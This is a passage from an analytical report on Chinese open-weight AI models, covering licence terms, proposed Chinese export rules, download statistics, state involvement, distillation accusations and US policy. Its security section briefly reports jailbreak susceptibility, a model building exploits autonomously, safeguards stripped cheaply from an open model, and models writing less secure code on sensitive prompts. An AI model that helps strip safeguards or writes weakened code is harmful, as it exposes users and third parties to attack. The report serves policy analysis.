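Google and Meta, whose custom licences had long annoyed developers, both switched to the more permissive Apache 2.0 in 2026. Brand and Lambert contrast this with the leading Chinese labs, but nationality explains only part of the difference. In December 2025 the French company Mistral released Devstral 2 under terms that, as Willison quotes them, give no rights to a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot, by comparison, lets a company of any size use K3 internally for free. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can afford to give models away, while Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Mistral depend mainly on income from their models.

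### What a small hosting company would owe

Suppose an independent company earns $30 million a year by running open-weight models on its own servers and selling access to them, and it wants to offer five Chinese models.

| Model | Licence | Extra condition for a host | At $30 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Display the name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Keep the copyright notice |
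| Kimi K3 | Custom | Agreement with Moonshot above $20 million in 12 months | Sign an agreement first |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Custom | Separate licence from Alibaba above $50 million in 12 months | No separate licence |
| GLM-5.3 | Custom | Security review by Z.ai above $10 billion in 12 months | No review |

The company's revenue averages $2.5 million a month, an eighth of the amount that triggers the display rules for Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi K3 is the only one of the five for which it needs permission. The $20 million limit applies to total revenue, so the company would need Moonshot's agreement even if K3 brought in only a few thousand dollars. It could avoid this by passing its customers' requests on to Moonshot or a Moonshot-certified host, but it would then be reselling someone else's service.

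If the company doubled its revenue to $60 million, it would need a licence from Alibaba as well. If a group with revenue above $10 billion bought the company, Z.ai's review would apply at once, however small the hosting business was. The Kimi K3 licence doesn't define "affiliates", and according to Brand and Lambert, neither does the GLM-5.3 licence. The Chinese version of Z.ai's licence uses a term that Chinese law defines, so the two versions might not cover the same companies.

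Hosts still accepted K3 quickly. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts of a model under a plain MIT licence can undercut its developer because they owe it nothing. One would expect equal prices if Moonshot takes a share, but the prices alone do not prove that it does.

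For American hosts, the agreement itself carries a legal risk. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban simply using downloaded weights. He reasons that a download might count as exempt "information". A contract with Moonshot is much easier to regulate. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries, and if Moonshot were on a sanctions list, a hosting agreement would clearly count as doing business with it.

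### Limits from the Chinese side

Three weeks before the K3 weights appeared, Reuters reported that the Chinese government might restrict such releases. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), cites three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether closed or open, including some not yet released. Officials had not settled the scope or timing, and two of the sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

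Chinese officials mainly feared that the United States could use Mythos, an Anthropic model built for cybersecurity work, to exploit flaws in Chinese software. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) explains that this led them to look at their own country's models, because if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, anyone could use it to attack China or a third country. But Chinese models were popular abroad because they were cheap and good enough for many ordinary tasks, and cutting off new releases could ruin that position. Trivium also noted that Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release.

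TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* drew the strongest conclusion from the talks, that the era of freely downloadable Chinese AI "could quietly close". On this reading, Chinese companies gave models away only while they needed attention, and the companies and the state would take back control once the models became valuable. The new licences of the following weeks seemed to fit this reading, as did Alibaba's closed models earlier in the year.

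The government's proposal of 16 October was much milder for open models. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts from export. Technology that companies have already made public, through open release or academic papers, is exempt. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. Until they adopt a final list, companies must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

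Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that, according to a ministry spokesperson, open release of new models would qualify for automatic licences, so a company could usually publish as soon as it had filed. Selling access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting it, but installing it on a foreign customer's machines would, and would normally need a licence. The outright bans include AI technology for generating and altering malicious code. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) connects the proposal with the July talks and concludes that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while the government gained more oversight.

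A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV gave more detail, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The account listed three tests for a restricted large model: more than 10^26 operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable in the world. Meeting any one seems to be enough. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country at all. The account added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad.

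Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) and Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) both exceed the size limit. The proposal does not apply to them because their weights are already public, but a successor of the same size would need an automatic licence before release.

The evidence so far suggests that the weights are staying open and developers are charging the large companies that resell them, a less dramatic reading than TNW's. Anyone can still download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and Alibaba has published a class of model that it used to keep closed. But the restrictions go beyond large resellers. Moonshot's threshold also covers fairly small hosts, Alibaba's terms extend to work assistants, and MiniMax forbids some uses altogether. Yakefu and Solaiman's forecast that open release would remain the dominant approach has held up, but Apache 2.0, once nearly the default licence, is now more typical of Alibaba's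 smaller models than its largest.

The export proposal could still change this. An automatic licence puts little burden on a company, but it gives officials notice of each important release and a procedure they could later make stricter.

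## How far Chinese open models have spread, and whether the state is behind it

The two most prominent figures for the spread of Chinese open models differ widely. Hugging Face says in its Spring 2026 report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from its Hub in the past year. Stanford HAI puts Chinese developers' share of Hub downloads at 17.1% between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers' 15.8%. Both figures come from Hugging Face's records, so they must differ in which downloads they count and over what period.

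### What the Hub figures count

Stanford HAI links its figures to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study by Longpre and colleagues that uses Hugging Face's download data. The figures are shares of all downloads, including downloads of models with no clear home country. These models, many of them made by individuals or scattered groups, account for about half of all downloads on the Hub. If they also accounted for half in the period Stanford covers, excluding them would double the Chinese share to about 34% and the American share to about 32%.

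The age of the models probably explains much of the rest. The Spring report illustrates the 41% with a chart of 2025 downloads. In Hugging Face's first post, Yakefu and Solaiman use a chart with the same label to support a narrower claim, that among models less than a year old, China's were downloaded more than any other country's. If the two charts are the same, the 41% leaves out older models, many of them American or European, that people still download in large numbers.

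The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, focuses on language models. Luong cites its finding that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in August 2025. Stanford HAI reports that Qwen passed Meta's Llama a month later to become the most downloaded family of language models.

| Measure on the Hub | Period | Chinese | American | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
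| Share of downloads (Stanford HAI) | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | All models, including those with no clear country |
| Share of downloads (Hugging Face) | 2025 | 41% | Below 41% | Probably models less than a year old |
| Share of new derivatives (ATOM Project) | Sept 2025 | 63% | Below 37% | Derivatives of American, EU and Chinese models |
| Total derivatives (Hugging Face) | 2025 | Qwen 113,000 | Llama 27,000 | Public models built on each family |

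These sources agree that Chinese models moved ahead during 2025, but they all use data from the Hub, so they are not independent. The 41% figure also appears in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen apply it to "the preceding year". If they took it from Hugging Face's March report, it describes 2025, not 2026.

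Alibaba's lead is largest in derivatives. In the third post, Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, over four times as many as on Llama, and only 6,000 built on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's number is low partly because few people can afford to fine-tune a model as large as R1, and because four of the six small models it distilled from R1 use Qwen as their base. Some derivatives take much less work than others. Luong's count includes compressed copies, so a volunteer who compresses one model in five ways adds five derivatives. About half of the models on the Hub have fewer than 200 total downloads each.

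Likes are an even weaker measure, because they record attention rather than use. R1 became the most liked model on the Hub, yet developers there built far more on Qwen.

Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Automated systems that test software may fetch the same small model repeatedly, which inflates its count. But a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for millions of customers. Most use inside China is also missing from the counts, because China restricts access to the Hub and developers there have alternatives such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The Hub figures are therefore better evidence of interest abroad than of total use.

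### Use in products

The House chairmen obtained a rarer kind of evidence from companies that run the models privately. Airbnb told them it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include any of this use.

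Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The chairmen chose these companies as illustrations, and three cases cannot show how common the practice is. Luong cites one venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American startups use Chinese base models.

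American companies were far ahead in 2025 in services that people use directly. Luong cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. These numbers do not contradict the Chinese lead in downloads, because web traffic leaves out models inside other companies' products, where open-weight models are most useful.

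The Chinese lead in open-weight models lasted into late 2026. In September, Hedlin wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. In the ranking that the House chairmen consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

### Geopolitics and public investment in the series

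Yakefu and Solaiman write in the first post that geopolitics has driven adoption. They report that Western organisations often want non-Chinese models for commercial use, but that startups and researchers often start from Chinese models anyway. The demand for non-Chinese models has brought attention to OpenAI's gpt-oss, Olmo from the American research institute AI2, and Mistral's models, and the ATOM Project cites China's momentum as a reason for its campaign. But Deep Cogito's American flagship was a fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, so a buyer who wants to avoid Chinese technology cannot rely on the nationality of the company that released the model. In Southeast Asia and Africa, where the first post reports heavy adoption of DeepSeek, price and support for many languages matter more.

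Yakefu and Solaiman call the Chinese ecosystem "organic" but give the state a considerable part in it. In their third post, they credit years of public investment in data centres, organised under a programme called East Data, West Compute. The programme set up eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters to move work from the crowded east to central and western regions. By 2025 China had about 1,590 exaflops of computing capacity (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), and Chinese sources expected the part meant for AI to grow by about 43% a year. Yakefu and Solaiman say R1 gave companies a reason to use this existing infrastructure, and AI+ then encouraged them to deploy AI widely.

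This appears to conflict with the argument that scarce computing power shaped Chinese models, but China could have plenty of computing capacity overall and still lack advanced chips. A national total includes many machines that are unsuitable for training a leading model. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where local governments offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity.

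The first post's wrong date for AI+ makes open release look like the fulfilment of a plan from 2017. AI+ actually appeared seven months after R1, and after Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot and Z.ai had published Qwen3, Ernie 4.5, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so it cannot have caused those releases. However, the plan actually issued in 2017 encouraged open-source platforms, as did the 2021 five-year plan, so general state support came well before R1.

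### The House chairmen's case for a state strategy

House committee chairs Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party) think the spread is much more deliberate. They call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC [People's Republic of China] strategy to expand global dependence" and say state policy and capital support it. They note that China's cabinet, the State Council, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

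The chairmen say Chinese developers can bear heavy losses because they have support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They say low prices then draw in foreign users, and the developers raise the cost once those users depend on them. The chairmen see the new licences and the reported talks on foreign access in 2026 as signs that this last stage has begun.

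The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that AI models could be harder to replace, because developers can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

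Composer 2 supports their point about hidden origins. The evidence for dependence is more mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt or changes the licence for later versions, whereas network equipment needs parts and updates from its maker. But a company that relies on getting steadily better Chinese models would still be exposed if new ones stopped coming.

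The chairmen also accept that American companies have ordinary reasons to choose these models. Their July letter to DoorDash, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), cites lower costs, competitive capabilities and greater customisation. These reasons explain the demand but not why Chinese companies supply the models so cheaply.

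### State design or commercial choice

A section headed "State-Directed Open AI" in Luong's paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes subsidies for electricity and AI use, funding for startups, and local investment in open-source projects. She observes that the number of open models grew as state support grew, but she says it is an open question whether China chose openness as a strategy or adopted it out of necessity. Several of the subsidies she lists would help a company with closed models just as much. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running any data centre, and some of the subsidies pay for access to models through APIs, which doesn't require published weights.

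Stanford HAI's researchers take a position between the series and the chairmen, concluding that state support contributed substantially but was not the only cause. The state paid for education and research that produced a large pool of engineers, and it helped build computing infrastructure. For open models, it mostly created favourable conditions instead of paying developers directly, although some local governments have begun to offer money specifically for open-source work. AI+ encourages universities to count open-source contributions when they assess academics.

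DeepSeek is the hardest case to reconcile with the theory that the state is behind the spread of Chinese open models. It grew out of a private hedge fund and, according to Stanford HAI, seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. Z.ai fits the chairmen's account better because state entities have invested in it, though Alibaba and Tencent have too.

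The strongest evidence that the state is behind the spread of Chinese open models would be that officials had told companies to publish weights, or had made funding depend on publishing them for foreign users. A State Council document that praises open source is weaker evidence, since governments often endorse what companies already do. The timing of AI+ suggests that happened here, and so does the behaviour of companies with alternatives to open release. ByteDance kept Doubao's main models closed and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max, which would be odd choices under a central plan to spread the best Chinese models abroad.

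The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. A state that wanted above all to make foreigners depend on Chinese models would be unlikely to want Moonshot to charge the companies that spread its models, or to consider cutting off foreign access. The chairmen reply that charging is the final stage of the strategy, but a company that published models to win attention and then needed income would also start charging. The licences are therefore consistent with both accounts. The talks on access show that officials wanted control over later releases, but do not show that they had ordered the earlier ones.

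On present evidence, companies' own commercial choices, supported by the state, explain the 2025 releases better than a state plan does. The state's role could grow, because officials have now stated an interest in the models' international influence, and the export proposal would give them a procedure for overseeing releases if it becomes final.

### The dispute over distillation

The chairmen also claim that much of China's apparent progress depends on American models. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee accused Chinese laboratories of "adversarial distillation", which means distilling a closed model against its owner's wishes. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen cite a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed that six leading Chinese developers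 had run such campaigns on an industrial scale, probably with their government's awareness. The developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

The advisory gives only limited support to the idea of a state plan, because the state could be aware of the campaigns without directing them. It is stronger evidence that the campaigns took place than of how much they contributed to the resulting models. Distillation can pass on a style of reasoning or skill at a task, but it does not supply a model's architecture or the software that runs it efficiently. R1-Zero also improved greatly at mathematics by trial and error, though outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished text used to train its base model contained answers from American models.

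Open-model advocates can fairly reply that distillation is an ordinary technique and that Chinese developers allow it on their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. That answers objections to distillation itself, but not to the use of fake accounts. American companies also supply Chinese laboratories legitimately. The chairmen cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to these laboratories.

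### Security and censorship

The three Hugging Face posts do not discuss security or censorship, although both affect whether foreign companies can safely use the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the center found that they were on average 12 times as susceptible as comparable American models to jailbreaking, the use of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

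By September 2026 officials were also worried about what the models could do. According to the House chairmen, NIST identified Z.ai's newest open-weight model as the most capable at cyberattacks of any released so far. An American developer found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny reports, citing the chairmen, that testers weakened the model's safeguards for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

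This last risk applies to any open model, Chinese or not, since anyone who can retrain a model can weaken its safeguards. Hedlin raises the same problem and argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models. The chairmen also raise a concern more specific to Chinese models, citing researchers who found that some wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

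Chinese content rules influence how developers select training data and tune models, so foreign users may receive answers that reflect those rules. Stanford HAI notes that users can remove the censorship fairly easily and that many companies do not see it as an obstacle. Privacy depends more on where the model runs. DeepSeek's own app may send data to China, but a company that runs the weights on its own servers largely avoids this risk. Stanford's researchers reported in December 2025 that nobody had verified a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system.

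### American responses

The US government began to treat open models as a strategic asset in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and OpenAI published gpt-oss the following month. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. Luong feared at the time that Meta was giving up on open releases, but Meta published open-weight models again later that year.

Congress took up the subject in September with the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from countries the US considers adversaries. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) that the bill showed Washington's anxiety and its habit of turning technology into a geopolitical contest.

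The House chairmen's 12 recommendations go further. They include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers available to federal agencies. Open-model advocates share the first aim but object to restrictions, as Delangue, Huang and others did in the letter they signed in the summer.

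The chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would address cases like Composer 2. A customer could see that an American product used a Chinese base model and decide whether that mattered. The list would be harder to keep accurate if several volunteers had merged, fine-tuned and compressed a model before a company downloaded it.
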